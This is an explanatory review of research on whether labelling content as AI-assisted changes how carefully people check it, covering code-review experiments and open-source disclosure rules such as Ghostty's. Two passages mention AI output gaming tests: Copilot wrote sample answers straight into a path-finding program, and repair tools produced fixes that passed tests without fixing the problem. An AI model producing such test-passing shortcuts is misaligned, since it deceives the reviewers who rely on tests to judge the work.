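# Whether labelling content as AI-assisted changes how carefully people check it

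## What a label could change, and how checking is measured

An AI label is a statement, shown with a piece of content, that an AI system produced or helped produce it. The content may be a news article, a code change or a suggested diagnosis, and the label may be a badge, a footnote or a line in a form. Disclosure means telling a reader or reviewer, through such a label, that AI was used. The European Union's AI Act requires disclosure for some kinds of content, and some open-source software projects require it of people who contribute code.

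One common argument for labelling rules is that people who know an AI was involved will check the content more closely and so catch more of its errors. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of experiments on how people use AI answers, cites research on deception in which people seldom questioned whether a statement was true unless something prompted them. A label might be such a prompt. But the argument makes several claims, and an experiment can support one without testing the others.

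### From the label to a corrected error

A label leads to a corrected error only if a reader notices it, doubts the content because of it, checks the content against something else, finds the error, and acts on the finding. If each step followed from the one before in 80% of cases, the label would lead to a correction about a third of the time. A reviewer who is short of time might doubt a paragraph but approve it anyway, consult a source that contains the same mistake, or find the mistake but decide it is too small to send back.

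Blanchard and colleagues group the steps under three terms. Skepticism is recognising that a response may be inaccurate or may need checking. Verification is checking it against one or more other sources. They distinguish attempted from successful verification, since a person can check and still miss the error. Reliance is whether the response affects the person's decision. The steps don't always happen in this order. Someone can be skeptical of an answer and still rely on it, or reject it without checking it. The second case matters a good deal for labels, because a reader who rejects content without checking it will reject sound content along with the flawed.

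Most experiments measure only whether people end up relying on the content. Of the 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues tabulate, all examine reliance, six examine verification and two examine skepticism. When reliance falls after a warning, it is therefore often impossible to tell whether people checked more or trusted less. Asking them afterwards is not a reliable way to find out. In one experiment in the review, people who searched with a language model reported a more satisfying experience even where their decisions were less accurate. Behaviour is better evidence of scrutiny, the effort a person spends on checking. It can be measured by time on the item, eye movements, searches, tests run and sources opened.

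Belief is another outcome separate from checking. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that labels lowered perceived accuracy but had limited effects beyond that. A reader may rate a labelled post as less accurate without reading it any more carefully. Blame is also separate from checking, because a label can change whom people hold responsible for a mistake that nobody caught.

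### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself, and so to miss the machine's errors. In the founding experiment, in 1999, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick compared people flying a simple simulator with and without a computer aid. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on this research, describes the experiment. Eighty students used a joystick to stay on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them also had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this half that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

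On six occasions the aid gave no prompt when the students needed to respond. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these events, and those without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions the aid gave a directive that the instruments contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reported these results to the industry as 41% against 3% for missed events and 65% for wrong directives. The aid still helped overall because it was right most of the time. Across all 100 events, students with it responded correctly to an average of 88.67, compared with 83.68 for those without it.

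The experiment is awkward for disclosure rules because these students already knew the source was a fallible machine. They put its reliability at about 82%, below the true figure of 94%, and still followed its wrong directives. Skitka then tried reminders on 144 more students. Neither adding the word "Verify" to every directive nor telling students that they must verify reduced either kind of error. Training that explained the two kinds of error cut the number of wrong directives students followed from 3.84 of six under ordinary instructions to 2.59, but it did not reduce missed events.

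Professionals showed a similar gap between their stated doubts and their actions. Aviation Today reported that nearly all the pilots in an airliner simulator shut down an engine in response to a false fire message. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots indicated that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

These experiments compare people working with a computer aid to people working without one. Everyone who had the aid knew it was a computer, and no group received the same directives from a person. The results are therefore only indirect evidence of how an "AI-generated" label would change the way a reviewer checks the same content.

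### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to discount a machine's output relative to equally good human output. The term comes from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015). Their paper, *Algorithm Aversion*, reports five studies of how people choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's. In the main task, participants saw the application data of real business-school students and predicted how well each had done. They then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's next forecasts or on human ones, which were usually their own. Only some participants had seen how the model performed on earlier cases before they chose.

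Humans made more error than the model every time, by 15–29% in forecasts about business students and by 90–97% in a second task about airline passengers. Yet people who had watched the model perform were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. This was true even of those who had seen it beat the human, taken as a group, and for them the difference was statistically significant in three of the four studies that allowed the comparison. Participants judged the model's mistakes more harshly than their own. In the first study, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 on a five-point scale among people who had seen no results and 2.49 among those who had seen the model's. Seeing their own, larger errors lowered people's confidence in themselves only from 2.70 to 2.47, which was not statistically significant.

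Four years later came a result that looks like the reverse. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, gave people identical advice and varied only its stated source, which makes their design much closer to a test of labels. In the first experiment 202 participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds" from either "an algorithm" or earlier participants, and guessed again. The measure was weight on advice:

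weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

A person who ignored the advice scored 0, and one who adopted it fully scored 1. The average was 0.45 for advice from the algorithm and 0.30 for advice from other people. At those averages, someone who first guessed 150 pounds would move to about 156 after the algorithm's advice and 154 after other people's. People also gave the algorithm more weight when forecasting song rankings (0.37 against 0.21) and romantic attraction (0.38 against 0.26). When Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the attraction result, the researchers on average expected people to give the algorithm less weight.

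The two sets of findings are compatible. As Logg and colleagues point out, when Dietvorst and colleagues showed participants no results, people either preferred the model or were indifferent. Participants became averse to the model after seeing it err. A label's effect therefore probably depends on the reader's experience with AI. Someone who has watched a chatbot invent a reference resembles the participants who saw the model err, while someone who knows AI mainly by reputation is closer to those in Logg and colleagues' study. Expertise matters too. Logg and colleagues also tested 70 US national security professionals, who gave little weight to advice from either an algorithm or other people. When the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than lay people's. If that generalises, a label may affect professional reviewers less than the public.

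A reviewer who learns that an AI did the work will search less and approve more if automation bias or appreciation dominates, but will doubt and reject more if aversion dominates. An organisation's own marketing can influence which dominates, since a firm that posts a disclaimer may also be advertising its tool as reliable. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that whether a label raises or lowers skepticism is an empirical question. Legislators have concentrated on automation bias, which *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) observes is the only psychological bias that the EU's AI Act names.

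Neither bias gives much reason to expect that disclosure rules will have their intended effect. Reviewers with algorithm aversion reject more work, but the founding studies don't show that they get better at telling bad work from good. Dietvorst's participants chose a forecaster, and Logg's adjusted their guesses of a man's weight (actually 164 pounds) toward nearly perfect advice, so neither group had an error to find.

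### Sensitivity and response criterion

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, separates skill at telling bad from good from mere readiness to object. Suppose that each item gives a reviewer some impression of how likely it is to be wrong. Flawed items tend to give a stronger impression than sound ones, but the two groups overlap, and the reviewer flags whatever exceeds some threshold. The hit rate is the share of flawed items flagged, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound items flagged. From these two numbers come two measures:

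d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance in standard deviations between the two groups of impressions, assuming both groups have the same spread. At d′ = 0 the reviewer is guessing. The response criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the groups. A reviewer with a positive c is reluctant to flag anything, and one with a negative c flags readily.

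Take an invented case in which a reviewer goes through 100 items, 20 of them flawed, under three conditions.

| Condition | Flawed items flagged (of 20) | Sound items flagged (of 80) | d′ | c | Correct judgments (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 12 | 8 | 1.54 | 0.51 | 84 |
| Label A | 16 | 24 | 1.37 | −0.16 | 72 |
| Label B | 16 | 8 | 2.12 | 0.22 | 88 |

Both labels raise the number of flaws caught from 12 to 16, and a study that counted only those would call them equally good. Under label A, though, the reviewer also flags three times as many sound items. Sensitivity has slipped a little and the criterion has dropped below zero, so the reviewer has become more suspicious and no more discerning. Under label B the extra flaws come at no cost in false alarms, and sensitivity rises. (The value of c falls here as well, which can mislead. The reviewer is no quicker to flag sound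 work; the midpoint from which c is measured has moved, because flawed items now stand out more.)

More suspicion can still be useful. Compared with no label, label A leads reviewers to catch four more flaws and raise 16 more false alarms, which is a net benefit if a missed flaw does more than four times as much harm as a needless rejection. More suspicion may also be the right response where AI-assisted items do contain more errors. But reviewers could get the same effect by deciding to reject more items, without knowing which ones involved AI, and someone has to deal with the sound work they reject.

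An experiment can distinguish the effect of label A from that of label B only if it includes sound items. If every item contains a planted error, either effect could explain a rise in detection. Even with sound items, the improvement under label B would be weak evidence if it came from one reviewer, because with 20 flawed and 80 sound items the standard error of each d′ in the table is roughly 0.35. For reviewers who flag every flawed item, or no sound ones, d′ has no finite value because z is infinite at 0 and 1. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total before computing the rates. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) applies this correction in a test of whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones.

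The pattern of label B does occur, at least with training. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports that analysts got better at telling AI-generated pictures from real ones after a session with example images. Their d′ rose by 0.36, while c shifted by −0.12, which was not statistically significant. Those analysts were judging where an image came from, which is easier to teach from examples than judging whether a piece of work is correct.

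Researchers have begun to apply the same analysis to oversight. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat the detection of inaccurate and unfair AI outputs as a signal detection problem. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies the analysis to language models that review other models' work. It argues that an overseer's accuracy can change because it gets better at telling correct work from incorrect work or because it flags errors more readily, and that the two call for opposite design changes. Of the 18 studies in Blanchard and colleagues' table, only one has sensitivity and response bias listed as its outcome.

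### An AI label compared with what?

The size of a label's effect, and sometimes its direction, depends on what the other participants saw. Many experiments, including one by Logg and colleagues, compare an AI label with a human label on identical content, which isolates what people think of machines relative to people. But without a disclosure rule, readers would usually see no label, so the relevant comparison for policy is between an AI label and no label.

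Comparing an AI label with a human-expert label can give a very different answer from comparing it with no label. If readers rated a text at 60 out of 100 when the label named an AI, 70 when it named a human expert, and 61 when there was no label, the first comparison would show a gap of ten points and the second a gap of one, because nearly all of the difference would come from the expert's reputation. The result also depends on who the human is. When Logg and colleagues let people stake a bonus on an algorithm's estimate or a person's, 88% chose the algorithm when the alternative was another participant's estimate, and 66% did when it was their own. A reviewer who could have done the work personally is closer to the second situation.

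Readers who see no label still make an assumption about who or what wrote the text, so an unlabelled group is not a neutral baseline. If they assume that a person wrote it, they will behave much like a group given a human label. If they already suspect AI, an AI label tells them little and its measured effect will be small. Readers' assumptions have probably shifted as AI writing has spread, which is a reason for caution with older results. They can also shift within a single experiment. Once some items carry an AI label, readers may assume the unlabelled ones are human work and check them less carefully. Detecting this requires another group that sees no labels on any item.

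The studies that Blanchard and colleagues review also use different baselines: conventional search, people's usual resources, or the same AI answer without a warning. Only the last keeps the content fixed and changes just the warning.

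## Code reviewers told that code was written by AI

In code review, one programmer checks another's change before it joins a shared codebase. The programmer who wrote the change submits it as a "pull request", and a reviewer approves it, comments on it or asks for corrections. Code review suits experiments on labels because a researcher can show two reviewers the same code, tell only one of them that an AI wrote it, and compare what they do. Whether the code contains a bug is usually a matter of fact, so the researcher can count the errors each reviewer catches as well as the minutes each spends.

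Reviewers who learned that code came from an AI looked at it for longer in one experiment and fixed more of its bugs in another. In a much larger experiment, the label made no clear difference to which changes reviewers accepted. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, compare several of these studies and call the evidence mixed, with results that depend on the task and on what the researchers measured.

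### Longer looks at labelled code

Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, recorded the eye movements of 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations, who had seven years of experience on average. Each participant reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines, with up to ten minutes for each. The code came from versions of two popular open-source projects that predate ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, so people had written all of it. In two of the four files, the researchers marked one or two segments as AI-generated. They highlighted each of these segments and labelled it with a block of comments giving the name of a fictional tool, CodeForgeAI, a date and the prompt that had supposedly produced the code.

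The experiment used a crossover design, in which each reviewer saw two files with labels and two without. The researchers rotated the files so that 16 reviewers saw any given segment with its label and the other 16 saw it without. This guards against mistaking the effect of a slow reader or a hard piece of code for an effect of the label. The researchers also used the statistical model to check whether the order of the files, or having already seen a label, changed reading times, and found no credible sign of either.

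Eye trackers divide reading into fixations and saccades. In this experiment, a fixation was a pause of more than 200 milliseconds on one spot, when a reader takes in what is there. A saccade is the quick jump between fixations. Khojah and colleagues measured how long someone spent on a segment by adding up the time of the fixations on it. They measured how closely the person read by the length of the saccades, reasoning that short jumps mean line-by-line reading and long ones mean skimming.

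Reviewers fixated for longer on code labelled as AI-written. The estimated effect on the logarithm of fixation time was 0.33 (95% credible interval 0.09 to 0.56), which means about 39% more time (9% to 75%) before the model's adjustments for particular segments. With those adjustments, the label made no meaningful difference to very short pieces of code. On six lines of nested conditions that normally took about 15 seconds, reviewers spent five seconds more, an increase of a third. On a 25-line segment they spent 15 seconds more, an increase of 60%. Complexity seems to have mattered more than length, since a simple five-line function that resembled its neighbours did not show the same effect. At the rate for the 25-line segment, 500 lines of similarly complex code would take an extra five minutes.

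Reviewers' saccades, the jumps their eyes made through the code, were about the same size for labelled and unlabelled code. The estimated effect was 0.01, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.10, so the data are hard to reconcile with a change of much more than 10% in either direction. Reviewers did spend longer on the labelled parts. The "same scrutiny" in the paper's title refers to the similar saccades. If scrutiny also includes time spent, the label increased it.

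It is hard to say how much the saccade result should count against labels. A reviewer who reads a function twice at the same pace checks it more thoroughly without making shorter saccades on average. Researchers also disagree about what short saccades mean. Bertram, Hong and colleagues (2020), in *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review*, predicted that reviewers who distrust a patch would make shorter saccades, because they expected distrust to make the search more random and less efficient. Fixation time is ambiguous too, since people look longer both at what interests them and at what confuses them. Khojah and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who fixated longer on buggy code also found more bugs, but that is a correlation and may only show that diligent people do both.

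The researchers planted faults in every file, so they could have tested directly whether a label affects how many errors people catch. But they did not score whether anyone found the faults, and they told participants that they would not assess performance. The study therefore gives good evidence that a label attracts attention, but it doesn't show whether that attention helps people catch errors.

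Two features of the design make even the result on time hard to interpret. The label contained a prompt to compare with the code and came with highlighting, so some of the extra seconds may be due to these rather than to learning that AI was involved. Participants had also heard that their imaginary company allowed AI-generated code only if it was labelled, so they may have assumed unlabelled code was human work and read it a little less carefully. The experiment had no label-free group to rule this out.

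### What reviewers said and what they did

After the session, 20 of the 32 participants said they had reviewed labelled and unlabelled code in the same way. "Pretty soon, I just decided that it's all code," said one engineer with 12 years of experience. But these participants still tended to give the labelled segments some extra attention, which they described as a quick check for obvious problems. Many participants said they reviewed labelled code more thoroughly. Their eye movements showed that they spent more time on it, but not that they read it more closely.

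Trust in AI did not reliably shorten reviews. The clearest mismatch between what a reviewer reported and what the recordings show involved a software test manager who trusted AI-generated code more than human code. This person reported not paying much attention to the labelled segments unless there was time to spare, but spent more time on them.

Reports like these are a reason to be cautious about surveys, in which programmers describe a much stronger reaction to AI-written code. In Rahman and colleagues' survey of 239 practitioners, 61% said they require more evidence before approving it. The reviewers surveyed in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) said they were less willing to accept it without an explanation, even when automated tests passed. Programmers may well hold these standards, but Khojah and colleagues' findings give reason to doubt that programmers can say accurately how far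 they apply them.

The other 12 participants said they looked for different things in labelled code, depending on what they expected AI to get wrong. Those who trusted AI more expected the logic to be sound and concentrated on readability and style, while those who trusted it less concentrated on the logic because they expected code that would pass its tests and still do the wrong thing. One of the less trusting developers spent about two minutes on one labelled segment and returned to another later. If both kinds of reviewer are common, the label will draw some reviewers' attention towards serious bugs and others' away from them, and an average across all reviewers could show no change.

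The interviews also suggest why reviewers spent the most extra time on complex code. A game developer said that strangely complicated code from a human probably has a reason behind it, because someone went to the trouble of writing it, while the same code from an AI just looks strange. Here the label removed the benefit of the doubt that reviewers normally give colleagues. That seems to help when the complexity is pointless but to waste reviewers' time when the code needs it.

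Fourteen participants used the prompt in the label. Five treated it as a requirement and looked back and forth between it and the code to see whether the tool had produced what the author asked for. Seven treated it as documentation, reading it first to learn what the code was for, and two did both. One reviewer criticised the author, writing that the prompt was unclear and that unclear prompts lead AI to make things up. Reviewers need some idea of what code should do in order to check it, and they could get this from the prompt but not from a bare "AI-generated" badge.

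### Accepting and rejecting changes

Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, tested decisions instead of attention. Their 385 participants each reviewed a set of changes that included a proposed revision, which is a replacement for a specific piece of code, written in response to a reviewer's comment. On platforms such as GitHub, a programmer can accept such a revision with a single click. Some participants saw an AI label on the revision and others saw a human label, and the surrounding code was either simple or complex. Each participant saw only one combination, so nobody could guess the experiment's purpose by comparing conditions.

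The researchers also accounted for whether the revision was correct. This let them distinguish accepting a wrong revision from rejecting a correct one, and so tell whether reviewers were judging better or were only more suspicious.

The label had no statistically supported effect on either mistake. Participants accepted wrong revisions significantly more often when the code was complex, but there was no supported evidence that the AI label changed the effect of complexity. These results give some reason to doubt the hopeful reading of Khojah and colleagues. Their reviewers gave labelled segments the most extra time when the code was complex. Singh's participants also most needed help with complex code, but the label did not noticeably reduce their mistakes.

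A null result from 385 people counts against the idea that disclosure greatly changes how people review code, but it leaves room for a moderate effect. With one decision per person, about 192 people judged a revision under each label. If half of those revisions were wrong, only about 96 people per label judged a wrong one, and acceptance of wrong revisions is the outcome that matters most for safety. The margin of error on the difference between those two groups could be as large as 14 percentage points, so the study might easily miss a drop in acceptance from 50% to 42%.

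A second recent experiment had a similar result. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026), each participant rated four pieces of code, three of which contained planted bugs. Each piece came with a note stating whether its author was a junior or a very senior engineer and whether the author had used AI. Seniority biased the ratings but the AI disclosure did not, which shows that participants read the notes and could be swayed by information about the author. A plausible reason for the difference, suggested by the title, is that disclosing AI use tells reviewers little where everybody uses it.

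In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) had 1,026 engineers evaluate identical Python code. The engineers rated its author's competence 9% lower when they believed the author had used AI. The lower rating doesn't necessarily mean that they examined the code any differently.

Labels that imply quality can change what reviewers accept. Papotti, Paramitha and Massacci (2024), in *On the acceptance by code reviewers of candidate security patches*, asked 72 master's students to judge fixes that automated repair tools had proposed for security vulnerabilities. The researchers first described all the tools as general-purpose, then told students that some of the fixes came from a tool specialised in security, which was false for one group. Students switched to adopting the "security" fixes significantly more often, whether or not the fixes were correct. They had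 known from the start that a machine wrote every fix, so the change came from the claim of expertise. In signal detection terms, students seem to have lowered their criterion for accepting a fix without becoming more sensitive to whether it was correct, which is dangerous because more wrong fixes get through.

### Earlier experiments

Experiments on machine labels began before programmers had chatbots. The first ones attributed code to automated program repair tools, which search for a small edit that makes failing tests pass. In *Biases and Differences in Code Review using Medical Imaging and Eye-Tracking*, Huang, Leach and colleagues (2020) put 37 students in a brain scanner and showed them 60 real pull requests, each with a picture of a man, a woman or a computer as its supposed author. Different students saw different pictures with the same code, and they had 25 seconds to accept or reject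 each request.

Students accepted 84.4% of the requests they thought came from women, 79.7% of those from men and 78.0% of those from machines. The differences among the three labels are statistically significant overall, and Huang and colleagues conclude that people are less likely to accept machine-written code. But most of the variation comes from the high rate for women. The difference between machines and men is 1.7 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2.4 points based on about 570 decisions under each label, so the true difference could easily be zero. Review time averaged 21.7 seconds for both men and machines, though the 25-second limit left little room for a difference.

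The students' comments afterwards were less neutral. Humans wrote all the code, but in the survey the students made 23 remarks that the supposedly machine-written changes were worse and eight that they were better. Some called these changes more confusing and harder to read. These opinions had at most a small effect on which changes the students accepted.

Bertram and colleagues had ten students review six fixes to a large Java program, with up to ten minutes for each and free access to the whole codebase. Three fixes, chosen at random, carried the name of a repair tool, and the other three carried the name of a human developer. Students spent about 350 seconds on a fix under either label. They accepted 60% of the machine-labelled fixes and 52% of the human-labelled ones, and were right about 65% and 60% respectively. None of these differences was statistically significant, which is unsurprising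 with 30 decisions per label.

However, the students spent that time differently. They looked more at the changed code when the fix was labelled as human-written, but when it was labelled as machine-generated they looked more at the unit tests, which are small programs that check whether the code behaves as intended. It was sensible to examine what the tests covered, because repair tools of that period often produced fixes that passed the available tests without solving the underlying problem. The result also shows that measuring only total time can miss a change in how people check. With ten participants, the finding is only suggestive.

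Only one experiment in this group found that disclosure led to better work. In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 28 participants, mostly students, three Java projects containing code from GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant. The researchers had chosen prompts that led Copilot to make 12 mistakes of various kinds. For example, it gave lions feathers in one project, and in another, which required finding the lowest-cost path through a grid, it wrote the answers to the sample problems straight into the program. The researchers told only half the participants at the start that Copilot had written the code. Everyone had 20 minutes per project to find and repair the faults, and could run the program, use a debugger and ask Copilot for help.

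The informed group repaired 57.7% of the bugs and the uninformed group 44.6%. The informed group did better on eight of the 12 bugs, worse on one and equally well on three. They also spent more time in eye fixations (254 seconds per project against 207) and rated their own effort higher. They used the editor's search tools more often to trace how parts of the program connect (4.6 times per project against 2.8) and used Copilot nearly twice as often, but the differences in search tool and Copilot use were only marginally significant.

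This is the best evidence that telling programmers that AI wrote the code can help them, but it is fragile. The difference in repairs had a p-value of 0.042, with 14 people in each group. Tang and colleagues also compared the groups on more than 20 measures of behaviour, gaze and workload. At the looser threshold they used for marginal results, about two of these would be expected to differ by chance. They reported more than two, and nearly all were consistent with people trying harder, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, though it could still explain much of the 13-point gap in repairs.

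Every piece of Copilot's code in the experiment contained a bug, which would normally make it impossible to tell better judgment from greater suspicion. Repairing a bug is a stricter test than flagging one, though, because a suspicious participant still has to work out what is wrong and fix it. The experiment does not show how much time programmers would waste on bug-free code if they were told that AI wrote it.

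### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Participants | Comparison | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khojah and colleagues | 32 practitioners | AI label or no label | Read and comment on code | More time on labelled code, same closeness of reading; errors caught not scored |
| Singh and colleagues | 385 developers | AI or human label | Accept or reject a revision | No supported effect on accepting wrong revisions or rejecting right ones |
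| Tang and colleagues | 28, mostly students | Told or not told | Find and repair bugs, with tools | More bugs repaired, more effort |
| Bertram and colleagues | 10 students | Machine or human label | Accept or reject a fix | Same total time, more of it on tests; no clear effect on decisions |
| Huang and colleagues | 37 students | Machine, man or woman | Accept or reject within 25 seconds | Slightly lower acceptance for machines |

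Some of the disagreement disappears when effort and decisions are considered separately. Labels changed how people looked at code in all three experiments that compared eye movements with and without a machine label or disclosure in a realistic task. Clear changes in what people decided were much rarer. This would make sense if labels prompt doubt but most doubts don't change the decision, either because the reviewer finds nothing or because the code was sound.

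Whether doubting the code helps a reviewer find problems depends partly on how they can check it. Tang's participants could run the program and see it fail. Khojah's had no tests, and Huang's had less than half a minute. Looking at a function for an extra 15 seconds is much less informative than running it. If this is the main reason for the difference, disclosure will help most in teams where reviewers have time and working tests, and least where reviewers skim changes before approving them.

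Unlike the other experiments, Tang's also used a true disclosure and code with faults typical of AI-written code. Several participants were baffled by the answers hard-coded into the path-finding program and thought the numbers must have some special meaning. Someone who knows that Copilot wrote the code can guess sooner that they have none. In Khojah's experiment, people had written all the code, so knowing how AI goes wrong could not have helped anyone find the faults. False labels are the right way to isolate the effect of a belief, but they remove one of the main ways a real label could help, so experiments that use them may understate the value of disclosure in practice.

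Tang's uninformed group saw no label, whereas Singh's comparison group saw a human one, but this difference explains less than it might seem to. Afterwards, 11 of the 14 uninformed participants said they had not realised an AI wrote the code, so most of them were probably reading it as human work. Reviewers are less likely to make that assumption now that AI-written code is common, so an experiment like Tang's might find a smaller effect today.

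The difference between the two results may also be mostly chance. Small experiments produce significant results mainly when chance exaggerates the effect, and Singh's experiment had almost 14 times as many participants as Tang's. If disclosure truly improved results by a few percentage points, one study could easily report a gain of 13 points and the other no gain. Distinguishing chance from the explanations based on tools and true labels would take a large experiment in which reviewers can run real AI-written code, some sound and some flawed, and only half the reviewers know that AI wrote it.

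## Open-source projects that require contributors to disclose AI use

Open-source contributors usually decide for themselves whether to label their code as AI-assisted, whereas researchers made that decision in the code review experiments. Many open-source projects now have rules about disclosing AI use. These projects show what happens to disclosure when reviewers are short of time and contributors have reasons to hide their use of AI.

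### How a change gets in, and why maintainers want to know

An open-source project keeps its code in a repository, usually on GitHub. An outside contributor copies the repository, edits the copy and saves the edits as "commits", each with a short message describing it. The contributor then opens a pull request describing the change. Automated tests run, and a maintainer, one of the people in charge of the code, reviews the change and eventually merges it into the project or closes the request. Many maintainers are volunteers.

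Maintainers often know nothing about the person submitting a change. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites a count in which casual contributors were 49% of contributors to popular GitHub projects but wrote under 2% of the commits. When the contributor is a stranger, a maintainer has to judge from the pull request itself how well that person understands the code. A long, tidy change used to be fair evidence of effort, but a coding agent can now produce one in minutes.

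Some maintainers want disclosure so that they can check the code more carefully. According to Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, supporters see disclosure as a warning that the submitter may not fully understand the code. Disclosure also helps projects trace code that a model has copied from its training data, which could create legal trouble. ESLint, a tool that checks JavaScript code, asks for disclosure so that maintainers can "perform appropriate reviews", as Hora and Robbes (2026) note in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*. By contrast, the database project ClickHouse compares AI to a keyboard and doesn't ask contributors to mention it. The Linux kernel recently stopped asking for model names in commit messages, to avoid giving companies free advertising.

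Maintainers may also want contributors to disclose AI use so that they can spend less effort reviewing AI contributions. *Changes to our Contribution Policies* (2026), from the Godot Foundation, the organisation behind a popular game engine, describes reviewing such work as demoralising. Reviewing is tedious, but reviewers find it rewarding when they are teaching someone who may become a maintainer. It is much harder to justify giving up free time if the feedback goes to a machine.

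### Ghostty's rules from 2025 to 2026

Mitchell Hashimoto created the terminal emulator Ghostty and maintains it in his free time. In 2025 he began requiring contributors to disclose any use of AI tools in their pull requests (PRs). He said disclosure would help maintainers "assess how much attention to give a PR", in a passage quoted in *Mitchell Hashimoto on the AI-Assisted Future of Open Source* by SpecStory, a company building software to record AI coding sessions. Hashimoto liked to coach inexperienced contributors until their code was good enough to merge, but saw no need to make that effort for an AI.

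Hashimoto wanted to catch bad code, but he also expected disclosure to show him where to spend effort and where he could save it. If it worked as he intended, reviewers would spend less time on some labelled requests, which is almost the reverse of the usual argument for labels.

Within weeks, about half of Ghostty's pull requests disclosed AI use. Many contributors were evidently willing to comply, although the figure leaves out anyone who used AI without disclosing it. Hashimoto said he used to get one bad pull request every six months and now got one every other week, roughly a 13-fold increase. In a project as active as Ghostty, that is probably still a small fraction of the requests that disclosed AI use, so the disclosures would have helped him little in picking out the bad ones.

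Hashimoto tightened the rules on 22 January 2026. In *Updated AI usage policy for contributions* (mitchellh, 2026), he wrote that AI agents had removed the "natural effort-based backpressure" that once limited careless work, and that bad contributions had increased tenfold or more. Outside contributors could now submit AI-generated work only for issues (reported bugs or planned features) that the project had already accepted. Maintainers would immediately close other AI-generated submissions from outsiders and permanently ban anyone who submitted bad AI-generated content. When a user suggested that contributors name the model as well as the tool, Hashimoto replied that he mainly needed to know that AI was used. He planned to require full transcripts of AI sessions, matched to the code they produced, once enough tools supported it.

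A March 2026 copy of Ghostty's *AI Usage Policy* doesn't list the restriction to accepted issues, but it requires more than disclosure. Contributors must state which tool they used and how much of the work it did, and be able to explain without AI's help what their changes do and how they fit into the rest of the program. Those who submit obvious "slop" go on a public list that blocks them from contributing again and that other projects can use. Maintainers are exempt because they have shown good judgment, and many of them use AI themselves.

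By May, Ghostty had added a requirement to its contributing guide for all first-time contributors, whether or not they use AI. They must briefly describe the proposed change in their own words and wait for a maintainer to vouch for them. Software closes pull requests from anyone without this approval. According to the guide, the project used to trust people by default, but AI put an end to that.

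These later rules address problems that disclosure did not solve. A contributor can write "made with Claude Code" in seconds, so the 2025 rule did nothing to restore the effort that used to discourage careless requests. Maintainers also still had to read the change and ask questions to find out whether the contributor understood the code. Under the vouching system, a maintainer can read a short note before anyone submits code, which takes much less time than reviewing a thousand-line change. Part of the burden falls on honest newcomers, including those who never use AI.

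Labels also become less informative as AI use spreads. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, de Icaza (2026) estimates that 80% of the pull requests to his terminal project now involve AI. He also reports that AI-written fixes have gone from mostly wrong to roughly right over the past year. In *PRs NOT Welcome*, MacManus (2026) reports that Flue and tldraw now refuse all pull requests from outsiders instead of sorting through them, partly because AI usually writes them, and that the maintainers prefer to use their own agents.

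### How common the rules are

Two counts of AI policies, published a few months apart in 2026, give similar results.

| | Hora and Robbes | Hora and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Where they looked | 1,000 popular GitHub repositories | 2,000 popular GitHub repositories, plus 36 well-known projects and organisations |
| AI policies found | 118 | 281 |
| Allow AI-assisted code | 78% | 83.3% |
| Require disclosure | 51% | 48.8% |
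| Require human involvement | 74% | 67.3% (a high level) |

Hora and Robbes call the last requirement a "human in the loop", a term that usually means a person who must review or approve an AI's output before it takes effect. Here that person is the contributor, who must check and understand the code before submitting it for the maintainer's review. More policies require the contributor's check than require disclosure, which suggests that projects care more about whether someone has understood the code than about how it was produced.

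The percentages refer only to projects that have an AI policy, and most popular projects in both studies had none that the researchers could find. The 60 disclosure rules that Hora and Robbes counted amount to 6% of the 1,000 repositories. That count may be slightly high, since it includes Electron, a toolkit for building desktop apps, whose policy says only that "we encourage disclosure". The rules are also very new. Of the 92 files devoted entirely to AI policy that Hora and colleagues tracked, 84 were created in 2026. Maintainers had already revised about half.

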